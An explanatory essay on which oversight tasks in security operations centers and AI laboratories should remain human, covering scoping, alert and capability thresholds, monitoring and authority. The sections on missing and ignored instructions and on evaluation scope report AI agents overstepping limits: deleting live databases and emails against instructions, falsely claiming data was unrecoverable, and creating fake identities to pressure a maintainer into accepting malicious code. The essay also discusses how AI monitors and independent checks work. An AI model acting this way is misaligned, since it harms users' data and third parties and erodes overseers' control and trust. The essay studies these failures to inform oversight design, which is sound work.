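# Which Oversight Tasks Should Stay Human as Security and AI Safety Work Is Automated

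## What security and safety oversight consists of

Overseeing a computer system means watching what it does, judging whether something has gone wrong, and stepping in if it has. Large organizations commonly give this work to a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors their networks and systems for signs of attack. Companies that build advanced AI similarly test their own models for dangerous abilities before release and monitor how the models behave afterwards.

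Software has long done much of the watching, and AI agents have recently begun to do some of the judging and stepping in. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a database search or the controls of a firewall. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, highlights that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, can act directly on the systems they connect to. For example, an agent with the right permissions can cut a laptop off from the network, whereas a chatbot can only recommend doing so.

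An oversight task is one step in watching over a system: deciding what to watch, when to react, what happened, what to do, or who is accountable for it. A machine may do one of these tasks very well and another badly, so it is hard to say which parts people should keep by considering oversight as a whole.

### One alert, from the log to the lessons

Suppose somebody logs in to an accountant's work account at three in the morning, from a country where her company has no staff, and starts copying files.

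Whether anyone notices depends on whether the company decided, long before, to monitor the file server and record who reads what. Such decisions are part of scoping, which means deciding which assets, behaviors or risks to protect, monitor or test, and what the people or programs doing so may do to them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends constant monitoring of networks, hardware, software, the physical premises, staff activity and outside service providers. A company with a limited budget will cover some of these thinly, and if it doesn't log access to the file server, every later step will lack the evidence it needs.

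The three o'clock login is an "event", which in this guidance means any observable occurrence involving computing assets, so every harmless login that night is an event too. A central system collects logs from many sources and applies detection rules to them. One rule might produce an alert, a notice that something may need attention, whenever an account connects from a new country and reads more than 500 files in an hour. The 500 is a threshold, the level of suspicion at which a fixed response begins. Lowering it to 50 would catch a thief who read files more slowly, but it would also send the SOC a false alarm each time the accountant closed the books from a hotel abroad. Nelson and colleagues advise tuning such systems until false alarms and missed attacks both fall to "acceptable levels", which the company has to define for itself.

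Large organizations run hundreds to thousands of rules like this one against tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports collected in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). Broader rules miss fewer attacks, but they can raise more alerts than analysts have time to review, which leads to what the field calls alert fatigue.

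The next step is triage, the first examination of an alert, which ends in closing it or passing it on. Usually a Tier 1 analyst does the triage, a Tier 2 analyst investigates the alerts that Tier 1 passes on, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and search for attackers that no rule has caught. In the accountant's case, the Tier 1 analyst checks whether she is traveling, learns that she is at home, and passes the alert on. If the activity meets the company's written criteria, someone declares an incident. This starts the response plan and may bring in lawyers, press officers and outside specialists.

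The investigators then reconstruct the sequence of events, work out which accounts and machines the intruder touched, and look for the cause, which might be that the accountant typed her password into a fake login page the week before. Meanwhile, somebody has to choose a response. Disabling the account stops the copying but warns the intruder, while watching for another hour might reveal which other accounts the intruder controls. If the evidence leads to the payroll server, somebody also has to decide whether to shut down payroll. Nelson and colleagues note that an organization's leadership may hold the authority over such high-impact steps, and they expect its policy to name the roles that can disconnect or shut down equipment.

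The review comes after the sign-off and the repair. Reviewers might find that the thief had taken 400 files a night for a week, just under the rule's limit, in which case the limit needs to change. Older versions of the guidance placed this review at the end of an incident. Since recovery now often takes weeks or months, the current advice is to share lessons as soon as they are found, so that people can use them in scoping and rule-writing during the response.

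### The same tasks in an AI laboratory

At an AI laboratory, the chain moves more slowly, and the system being monitored is the company's own product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes the chain fairly fully. Such frameworks have also become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

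The laboratory first chooses which risks to assess and writes threat models, which describe specific ways a model might cause serious harm. Anthropic's current list includes help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. A harm outside the list may get attention elsewhere in the company, but this process doesn't cover it, just as security monitoring doesn't cover the unlogged file server.

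For each threat, the laboratory sets a capability threshold at which a model needs stronger protections. It then runs evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The laboratory keeps monitoring the model once people are using it, including people inside the company. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring that examines records of internal use after the fact, as well as measures that block an action before it takes effect. When a monitor flags something, a person or an automated system has to sort the flag, much as a Tier 1 analyst sorts alerts.

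Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend and how to tell whether they do. They also check whether evaluations measure what they seem to measure, because evaluations are only useful if they do. For example, a researcher might deliberately train a model to have a hidden flaw and then see whether the laboratory's tests uncover it. The closest equivalent in a SOC is an investigation. But an investigator mostly wants to know what happened, while an alignment researcher often wants to know what a model would do in circumstances that haven't arisen yet, which is harder to check.

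All this evidence goes into an overall assessment of how likely an AI system is to be safe. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's specialists draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for its weaknesses. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must approve the report.

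OpenAI divides the work similarly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A governance document that OpenAI (2026) published in May also covers incident response and advice from outside experts, so oversight continues after release.

Oversight sometimes means deciding to delay a release. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers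 being willing, or legally required, to delay it at signs of trouble.

Side by side, the two chains look like this:

| Oversight task | In a SOC | In an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Choosing which systems and activities to log | Choosing which risks to assess and what to test |
| Setting thresholds | Writing detection rules and incident criteria | Fixing the level of capability that calls for stronger protections |
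| Triage | Closing an alert or passing it on | Sorting the behavior that monitors flag |
| Investigation and research | Reconstructing an intrusion and its cause | Running evaluations and alignment experiments |
| Approval | Permitting a disruptive response, such as a shutdown | Permitting an agent's action, or a new model's use inside the company |
| Judging the evidence | Concluding that the intruder is gone | Making the overall safety assessment |
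| Accountability | Answering for the damage and the response | Answering for the decision to release |

### Four stages at which a machine can take over

Saying that a company has "automated triage" doesn't specify which parts of triage are automated, or how much. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides any task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage separately, to any degree between fully manual and fully automatic. Researchers who study how people work with machines still use this framework.

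The paper's scale for the choice of action has ten levels. At level one the computer offers no help. At level four it suggests one option, and at level five it carries out that option if the person approves. At level six the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level ten the computer does everything and ignores the person. Companies may describe both levels five and six as keeping "a human in the loop", but if the person is away from the desk, the computer goes ahead only at level six.

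In the case of the accountant's stolen account, software collects the logs, so the first stage is automatic. A language model compares the login with her past behavior and writes a summary, which automates most of the second stage. The third stage is human, because an analyst reads the summary and decides to disable the account. A script then carries out the fourth stage by disabling it on forty systems at once. Another company might automate the third stage and leave the fourth to a person, with a program that picks out the infected machine and a technician who unplugs it.

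The stages also affect each other. The analyst who chooses the action knows only what the earlier stages delivered, so if the summary leaves out a second suspicious login, she will decide without knowing about it. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. This seems to be an example, since someone who used to read logs now reads summaries and has to know when to distrust them.

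### Machines triage, humans decide?

A common proposal is to automate the early stages and have people choose what action to take. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported several versions of it from a security conference held by the research firm Gartner. Upendra Mardikar, head of information security at the financial company TIAA, said, "We have to have a human in the loop." Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, welcomed AI that analyzes alerts, but couldn't imagine it soon handling crisis communications, strategic risk analysis or the hunt for the most skilled state-backed hackers. This division of work is attractive because software is fast and its performance doesn't drop with repetition, while people know their organization and can be held responsible.

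Dennis Xu, a Gartner analyst at the conference, however, doubted that employees would ever catch up with the pace at which companies build agents, and proposed that agents monitor other agents.

A more direct challenge to the formula is that people are the weaker checkers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem in the company's coding agent, which by default asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users who repeatedly click "approve" eventually stop paying close attention, which the company calls approval fatigue. This is closely related to automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. In August 2026 the company changed the default on most of its plans so that software screens the commands in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*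 defends the change on the ground that the software stops more dangerous commands than users do. If that holds generally, the formula puts people at the wrong stage, at least for routine approvals.

The two camps are partly arguing about different things. There are three separate reasons one might say that a human must decide, and evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

### Ability, independence and authority

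One reason to keep a task human is that people still do it better. Chuvakin's example is the unwritten practices of a SOC, which he calls tribal knowledge. He told Cybersecurity Dive that he had seen many models recommend actions that made no sense for the particular network. A veteran analyst would know, for example, that odd traffic at midnight comes from the old backup system.

This reason no longer applies when machines improve enough, or when someone writes down the team's undocumented knowledge and gives it to the machines. Setting it aside requires showing that a machine makes fewer serious errors than people do on the same cases under working conditions, including the rare cases where an error does the most harm. The comparison has to be with the people who actually do the job, at the end of a shift and with a full queue, rather than with an ideal expert who has plenty of time.

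Independence matters because a check needs information or judgment from outside the system being examined. Anthropic's August report contains a review of the risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. Even a good review by Claude comes from the family of systems whose safety is in question. For outside reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic promises to choose organizations with no financial interest in the company and individual reviewers with no close personal ties to its staff. This concern grows as AI does more of the checking. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight itself.

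How much a second checker adds to a monitor depends on whether the two miss the same harmful actions. If each misses one in ten and their misses are unrelated, about one in a hundred gets past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the second checker is a copy of the first and has the same blind spots, the figure stays at one in ten. The second checker should therefore be judged by its miss rate on the cases that the first has already missed. A model from another developer, or a log that the monitored system cannot alter, might do well on that measure. With evidence that it does, and that the monitored system cannot influence it, the outside check would still be necessary but would not have to be done by a person. A human checker may not be independent either, for example a manager who reads only the agent's own account of its work.

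Authority is a reason to keep a decision human because only people or institutions may set the aim and can answer for the result, however capable the machine is. For example, an agent might predict the consequences of shutting down payroll better than any executive, but the decision would still belong to the executives, because they have the mandate to weigh leaving staff unpaid against letting data be stolen, and the board can dismiss them if they choose badly.

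This reason would remain however well a machine scored on tests. Removing it would take a change in the rules, either in law, which in some fields assigns the duty of oversight to people, or in an organization's own constitution. It would also take a way of holding a machine to account that people would accept as real. A person doesn't have to approve every step, though. Leaders can decide in advance that software may isolate any laptop showing signs of ransomware, and then answer for that rule. Organizations already delegate this way to outside security firms, and Nelson and colleagues advise them to state in the contract whether the firm may, for instance, immediately deactivate a service to contain an attack. If software replaced the firm, people would still write the rule, set its limits and answer for the results.

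## Deciding what to protect and what to test

Scoping has four steps: finding the assets, ranking them by importance, deciding which data to collect about them, and authorizing what people and programs may do to them. AI agents can help with all four, but each step raises questions that they can't answer by running scans or searching databases.

The *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) is one of the most widely adopted guides to this work. Its "Identify" part covers inventories of hardware, software, services and data, and its "Govern" part covers the organization's mission, how much risk it will accept, and the responsibility of its leaders. Agents can do much of the identifying. Governing is harder to hand over, and some identification tasks include governance decisions that are easy to miss.

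### Finding the assets

A network scan sends a message to every address an organization uses and records which ones answer. From April 2023, *BOD 23-01*, a directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), required civilian federal agencies to run an automated search for assets every seven days and to start checking everything they found for known weaknesses every fourteen days. With login rights, the check for weaknesses can read much more than the asset search, including installed programs and missing updates.

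Suppose the accountant's company scans its internal network and within minutes finds a server that isn't in any inventory. Its operating system no longer gets security updates. An agent searches old purchase orders and learns that someone bought it in 2016 for a finance project. The agent also finds that the server sends one small file to an outside address every three months. An analyst could have worked this out in a day or so, but nobody had tried.

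People are not very good at keeping track of what needs protecting. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2025) points out that companies constantly connect new devices and retire old ones, while equipment for working from home drops out of view and comes back. People also forget about servers, so on ability alone, machines should do most of the searching.

Scans also miss some assets. CISA's directive left out short-lived assets, such as containers (packaged programs that may run for only a few minutes), and online services managed by outside companies. If the sales team keeps customer records in a web service that it pays for by credit card, a scan of the company's own addresses won't find the service, but an agent that can read the card statements might.

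Industrial sites are even harder to inventory. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, covers operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes in places like power stations and waterworks. It recommends a physical inspection as well as a digital survey, because owners may have to look at a component to understand its role in the process. CISA drew up a sample inventory with oil and gas companies in a virtual exercise. It couldn't visit any sites, so it started from process areas that the participants named, and it calls the resulting list notional. A camera or a robot could eventually replace the person who walks around the site.

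Under the same guidance, though, the inspection comes after the organization has identified the authority that requires the inventory, set its boundaries, and defined what counts as an "asset". One question is whether an employee's own phone counts if she reads work email on it. An agent can list all such phones, but counting them as company assets means monitoring them, and somebody has to decide whether the company will do that.

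### Ranking how much each asset matters

NIST's framework ranks assets by classification, criticality, resources and impact on the mission. An agent can measure things related to all of these, such as how many systems depend on a server, what kind of data it holds and how easily an intruder could break in.

The forgotten server is near the bottom of the list by most such measures. It handles a few megabytes a quarter, and no other internal system depends on it. Leaving it on would give intruders an easy way in, but if the small file is a tax return for a foreign subsidiary, switching it off would cause a missed filing. A capable agent might work out what the file is, but it could not look up whether the company plans to keep the subsidiary if the directors haven't decided.

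Ownership has the same difficulty. The purchase order names a project manager who has since left, and two departments inherited parts of the project. The agent can report which department used the server more, but the owner has to pay for a replacement and answer for a break-in, and a department takes on those duties only when a manager assigns them. An inventory's owner field records that assignment, so until a manager makes it, the agent has nothing to find. CISA gives this field medium priority, below a device's manufacturer and model. That seems too low for a case like this one, since without an owner nobody can approve replacing the server or shutting it down.

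More data wouldn't fully solve the ranking problem, because the correct ranking also depends on which risks the directors will accept. Suppose two companies have identical networks, records and budgets. If one company's directors would accept a week without service to prevent any leak of customer data, and the other's would accept a small leak to avoid the outage, the correct rankings differ. An agent can apply the directors' preference once they have stated it, which is why NIST's governance outcomes include a statement of how much risk the organization will accept.

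### Deciding which data to collect

An agent can compare the inventory with the incoming logs and list the machines that send no logs. In the example, it finds that the forgotten server keeps its login records for a week and doesn't send them anywhere. If an intruder logged in last month, the record of it is gone. The agent can also estimate what central storage would cost and which detection rules the new records would support.

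Some data are harder to justify collecting than others. NIST's outcomes include monitoring staff activity, but also managing legal duties on privacy and civil liberties. Logging every file that the accountant's account opens would help expose a thief who had stolen her password, but it would also give her employer a detailed record of her working day. An agent can calculate how many past intrusions the extra logging would have revealed, but this doesn't settle how much surveillance her colleagues should have to accept. In some countries, the company has to negotiate that with employee representatives.

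An agent that helps run the servers should not also choose which of its own actions to record, because it would be selecting the evidence for any later check on itself. That choice needs to be independent of the agent, and a separate program could make it, provided the agent can't change that program's settings.

### Authorizing a security test

In a penetration test, people or programs have the owner's permission to attack a system as an intruder would, to find its weaknesses. CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), a set of voluntary minimum practices, recommends regular tests by outside experts, partly to guard against overconfidence in existing defenses.

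Agents can now do a large part of the attacking. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) describes a trial of 19 models on 300 controlled servers, in which the best success rate was 69.3% with no advance knowledge of the targets. Longer attacks that move from one machine to another are harder. Markovic's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) covers a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. An agent that has lost track of the route may be unable to tell whose machine it has reached, and therefore whether that machine is in scope.

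Before a test, the client and the tester normally agree on written rules of engagement. The rules specify the addresses the tester may attack and those it must avoid, the permitted methods, the dates and hours, the people to call if something breaks, and what to do with any private data the tester finds. They might allow password guessing but forbid tricking employees or overloading a live service.

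Without that permission, the same acts are generally crimes. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one has. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, knowingly gaining unauthorized access is an offense even if it does no damage. CISA recommends legal protection, known as a safe harbor, for people who find and report weaknesses in good faith, but only under certain conditions.

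An agent therefore can't infer permission from what it can reach. Suppose the forgotten server sits in a rented data center and runs on hardware shared with other customers. The scan shows an open connection and a weakness that would let a tester in, but not whether the company's contract allows such tests or whether the company can give permission on the data center owner's behalf. An agent could find the relevant clause in the contract, but it would still need permission from someone entitled to grant it, and a signature alone doesn't prove that the signer had that right.

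### Missing instructions and ignored ones

When an agent does something its user never wanted, the fix depends on whether nobody had stated the limit or the agent crossed a stated one.

Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite an instruction not to change live systems. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, had declared a "code and action freeze". Afterwards, the agent generated text acknowledging explicit instructions not to go ahead without human approval. Its output also wrongly stated that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin then restored it by hand.

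Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation works whether or not the model follows its instructions, because it removes the agent's access to the live database. Repeating the instruction in stronger words would have been a weak remedy, because the model could still have ignored it.

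A case from February 2026 is harder to classify. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete or archive, and told it not to act without her approval. It started deleting emails anyway, apparently because the instruction had dropped out of the model's working memory when the software compressed her large inbox to fit. Messages from her phone telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer. Yue had given the instruction, but the model may no longer have had it when it acted. The agent later told her that it remembered the rule, but this is poor evidence that it had kept the instruction, since her question had just restated it.

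An agent can also apply a correct instruction to the wrong object. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data. The agent had unrestricted rights, so nothing prevented the deletion.

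Missing instructions are common because nobody can think of every unwanted action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent, built on OpenClaw, whose contribution a software project rejected because an AI had written it. The agent looked up the project's maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Few users would think to forbid that. The study classes 261 of 695 cases as boundary violations, in which an agent went further than the user understood the task to allow. It uses a separate label, unfollowed constraints, for agents that broke rules set before they ran. A list of permitted actions protects better against unforeseen actions than a list of prohibited ones, but it also blocks useful actions that the user forgot to permit.

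User complaints suggest the same thing. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 498 instances (7.5%) of agents acting outside the intended scope of the task. It counted another 276 (4.2%) in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 (1.2%) in which it asked needlessly. Users are probably more likely to report a deleted file than an unnecessary question, so the real gap may be smaller.

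People sometimes set the boundaries of a test wrongly. Centers (2026) reported in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that Irregular, which builds imitation networks for testing AI models as hackers, had left some of those networks connected to the real internet. A model in one of them could attack a real company while doing exactly what its testers had asked. The case for having humans set the scope of tests therefore can't rest on the assumption that they will do it carefully.

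### Choosing what an AI evaluation covers

An AI laboratory goes through the same four steps. It lists its models, including versions that only staff use. It ranks the harms they might cause, decides which records of their behavior to keep, and authorizes what a model may do during a test.

The company mostly chooses which risks to test for, through frameworks such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Outside evaluators add other tests, and academic researchers decide what their benchmarks measure. So far, people also choose the benchmarks for automated researchers. An agent could help by reading incident reports, proposing unlisted risks and writing test cases for them. But a company may also have to decide whether to delay a release so that it can test for emotional dependence on chatbots as thoroughly as it tests for help with weapons. The right choice depends on whose interests the company has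 to protect and how much delay is acceptable.

A behavior left off the list can look safe because nobody scores it. Many safety benchmarks, for example, check whether an agent causes harm. If a user asks for a summary of some files and the agent also reorganizes them without losing anything, such a benchmark would count the run as safe. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) instead scored whether agents stayed within their authority, using 6,864 runs across 24 combinations of model and supporting software. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of cases, according to SmarterArticles. The researchers suggest that current safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their permissions. If so, developers may also be neglecting to train the behaviors that evaluators leave out.

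Adding more tests of the familiar kind doesn't necessarily help. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models that performed similarly on ordinary validation data behaved differently under stress tests designed to resemble real use. So two models could pass the same evaluation even though only one of them is safe in a situation the evaluation didn't cover.

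Testers occasionally discover an unlisted behavior by accident. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that these occurred in permissive cyber tests involving real outside systems. In the most serious case, which Alspach (2026) describes in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A test that scored only progress toward the goal could have counted the fake identities in the agent's favor.

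A laboratory also has a conflict of interest, because every risk on its list can delay a product, which gives it a reason to keep the list short. Outside evaluators who can choose their own tests partly address this problem. In this case, the need for independence is a reason to involve other institutions, whatever tools they use.

### Can an agent infer the priorities?

A reasonable objection is that organizations reveal their priorities through their decisions. An agent could study which systems a company repaired first, what it spent on backups and which outages executives were woken up for. From thousands of such decisions, it might predict the company's ranking of assets better than a new security manager could. Li and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They agree that, under explicit assumptions, inferring a designer's intent from the goal the designer specified improves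 estimates of what the designer wants.

Inferring priorities from past decisions works least well for overlooked assets, where scoping most needs help. Nobody has made decisions about the forgotten server for years, and an agent might take that neglect as evidence that the server doesn't matter. Past decisions also reflect tight budgets, habit and mistakes. If a company always repaired its head office first because the technicians sat there, an agent could learn to rank assets by their distance from the technicians. A new law or a merger can also change priorities suddenly.

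These objections are all about ability, and better agents with better records could overcome many of them. An agent could notice that the server has no history and ask about it. Independence is also a weaker reason than it seems for keeping most scoping human. The agent needs facts from outside the network, such as the terms of the data center lease, but a contract database can supply them as well as a person can.

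Authority is still a reason to leave this decision to the directors, because even a perfect prediction of what they would choose is not their choice. They may want to depart from their past decisions, and a prediction doesn't give anyone the right to attack a rented server or monitor employees' phones. The directors could adopt the agent's ranking, perhaps after changing three of its four hundred entries, and it would then have their authority. This needn't take much of their time. CISA recommends reviewing security policies at least once a year and updating them when circumstances change.

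## Setting thresholds for alerts and for dangerous capabilities

Once a company decides what to monitor, it has to decide how suspicious an event must look before anyone responds. The rule in the accountant's case produced an alert at 500 files an hour. Someone may have picked that number by trying a few values and counting the alerts each one produced. A more principled method starts from the harm done by the two possible mistakes, which are responding to a harmless event and ignoring an attack.

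### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

Suppose a detector gives an event a probability p of being an attack. If the SOC responds, it wastes money only when the event is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. If the SOC ignores the event, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed attack. Responding is cheaper when

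p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Moving the terms with p to one side gives the rule:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs $50, roughly half an hour of an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion costs $500,000, the threshold is 50 / 500,050, or about 0.0001. The SOC should therefore investigate anything with more than a one in ten thousand chance of being an attack. For alerts right at that threshold, analysts would find nothing 9,999 times out of 10,000, and the company would still break even.

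The threshold depends on the response as well as the event. Reading an alert costs $50, but wrongly locking the accountant out while she closes the year's books might cost $5,000, which raises the threshold to about 1%. A 0.5% chance of an attack therefore justifies reading the alert but not disabling her account. The calculation also holds only if responding prevents the whole loss. If analysts recognize only half of the attacks they look at, each reading saves half as much on average, and the threshold for reading an alert doubles to about 0.02%.

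### Why most alerts are false

A SOC might handle 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day. Because harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one, about 99% of the alerts would be false even though the detector classifies 99% of events correctly.

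Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. The base rate is how common attacks are before the detector examines anything. With one malicious event a day instead of 10, the same detector would still raise 1,000 false alerts, and only one alert in a thousand would be real. A buyer therefore can't work out how many alerts will be worth reading from a vendor's accuracy figures alone. The buyer also needs to know how common attacks are on its own network, which depends partly on analysts' local knowledge. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. With the costs above, the average alert there would be just about worth reading.

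Under the cost rule, the alerts in the example are worth reading even though about a thousand of them are false. Each has about a 1% chance of being real, a hundred times the threshold. Reading all of them costs about $50,000 a day, while the attacks they reveal could cost nearly $5 million. These figures are illustrative. In practice, several malicious events often belong to one intrusion, and catching one of them may be enough. About one in a million of the events the detector didn't flag is an attack, which is below the threshold, so the SOC can ignore them.

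### When staff can read only 200 alerts

Suppose the analysts can read 200 alerts a day. If the detector outputs only yes or no and they read 200 of the 1,010 alerts at random, they will find about two of the 10 attacks.

A detector that scores events does better, because the SOC can raise the required score until about 200 alerts remain. At that setting, it might catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.19% of harmless events, which comes to 8 true alerts and 190 false ones. The analysts can read them all, but the SOC misses two attacks a day that it could have caught with a lower required score.

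If the least suspicious alert that analysts have time to read has a 0.5% chance of being real, the working threshold is 0.005, which is 50 times what the costs justify. Staffing determines this threshold, so doubling the team would lower it even if the costs of missing a real attack and reading a false alarm stayed the same. Reading one more alert at the current threshold would cost $50 and save about $2,500 on average, so this company should hire more analysts or let software do some of the reading.

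### What the machine has to be told

Software can do nearly all the calculation. It can estimate each event's probability, check those estimates against past cases, find the threshold with the lowest expected cost, predict how many alerts will follow, and calculate how much the staffing limit adds to that cost. But people need to tell it what costs to use, whose losses to count, and what the budget is.

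Cost estimates vary widely. Ndichu and colleagues quote an industry figure of $4.88 million for the average data breach in 2024. Using that instead of $500,000 would lower the threshold to about 0.00001. An agent can gather such figures and argue about which fits the company best.

An agent can calculate the threshold for any set of losses, but people who can answer for the choice should decide whose losses count, so this part of the task stays human for reasons of authority. Suppose that $100,000 of the $500,000 loss would fall on the company and the rest on customers whose data the intruder stole. If the company counts only its own share, the threshold rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005, and the customers bear more of the risk. The $50 for a false alarm may also leave someone out, such as an employee who has to explain her travel to the security team.

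### A simulation with unequal error costs

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested how much the threshold matters. They assumed a missed attack is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.0909. They trained two standard detectors on a public dataset of network traffic: logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

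They then compared three displays that an analyst might see. The baseline showed only the detector's verdict, with a cutoff of 0.5. The "misaligned" display showed raw confidence scores, and they assumed in the simulation that analysts would forward only alerts scoring at least 0.7. The "aligned" display used the cost-based threshold and calibrated scores. Calibration adjusts scores so that, for example, about 10% of the events scored at 10% are attacks.

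| Detector | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

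Compared with the baseline, the aligned rule cut the weighted cost about sixfold for logistic regression and fifteenfold for the random forest. These reductions are large, but smaller than the "orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. The evidence that the misaligned display does harm is weaker. The display raised the weighted cost for logistic regression, but for the random forest it slightly lowered the cost and barely changed the number of missed attacks.

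No analyst took part. Each display was in effect a fixed decision rule, so the results show the effect of moving a threshold, not how people react to confidence scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a follow-up with 25 students and 15 practitioners, which would address this. They also included a safety rule that passes on highly uncertain alerts even when they score below the threshold. But they defined high uncertainty as a score between 0.45 and 0.55, well above the threshold of 0.0909, so the rule could never have changed a decision.

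The simulation also left out the two difficulties from the earlier example, since attacks were common in its data and nothing limited how many alerts the analysts could read. A SOC that can handle 200 alerts a day couldn't use a setting that produces 18,007 false alarms, however low its weighted cost. The aligned rule still had the lowest weighted cost at cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1, but the researchers had to choose those ratios themselves.

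### How AI laboratories define dangerous capabilities

Like an alert threshold, a capability threshold can produce false alarms, which delay safe models, and misses, which may let developers release dangerous ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies and found that eight include conditions for halting development.

OpenAI tracks its models' capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and defines two thresholds for each. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit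 unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A third threshold, for sabotage, depends partly on how people use the model. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a company could cause a model to meet it by giving the model more permissions. The fourth threshold covers automated research. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would also meet it, if automated research was a plausible cause and further acceleration looked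 likely.

Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels" for the most severe threats. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment and proportionate protections before a model reaches a critical level. This is like a security operations center setting one threshold for reading an alert and a higher one for disabling an account.

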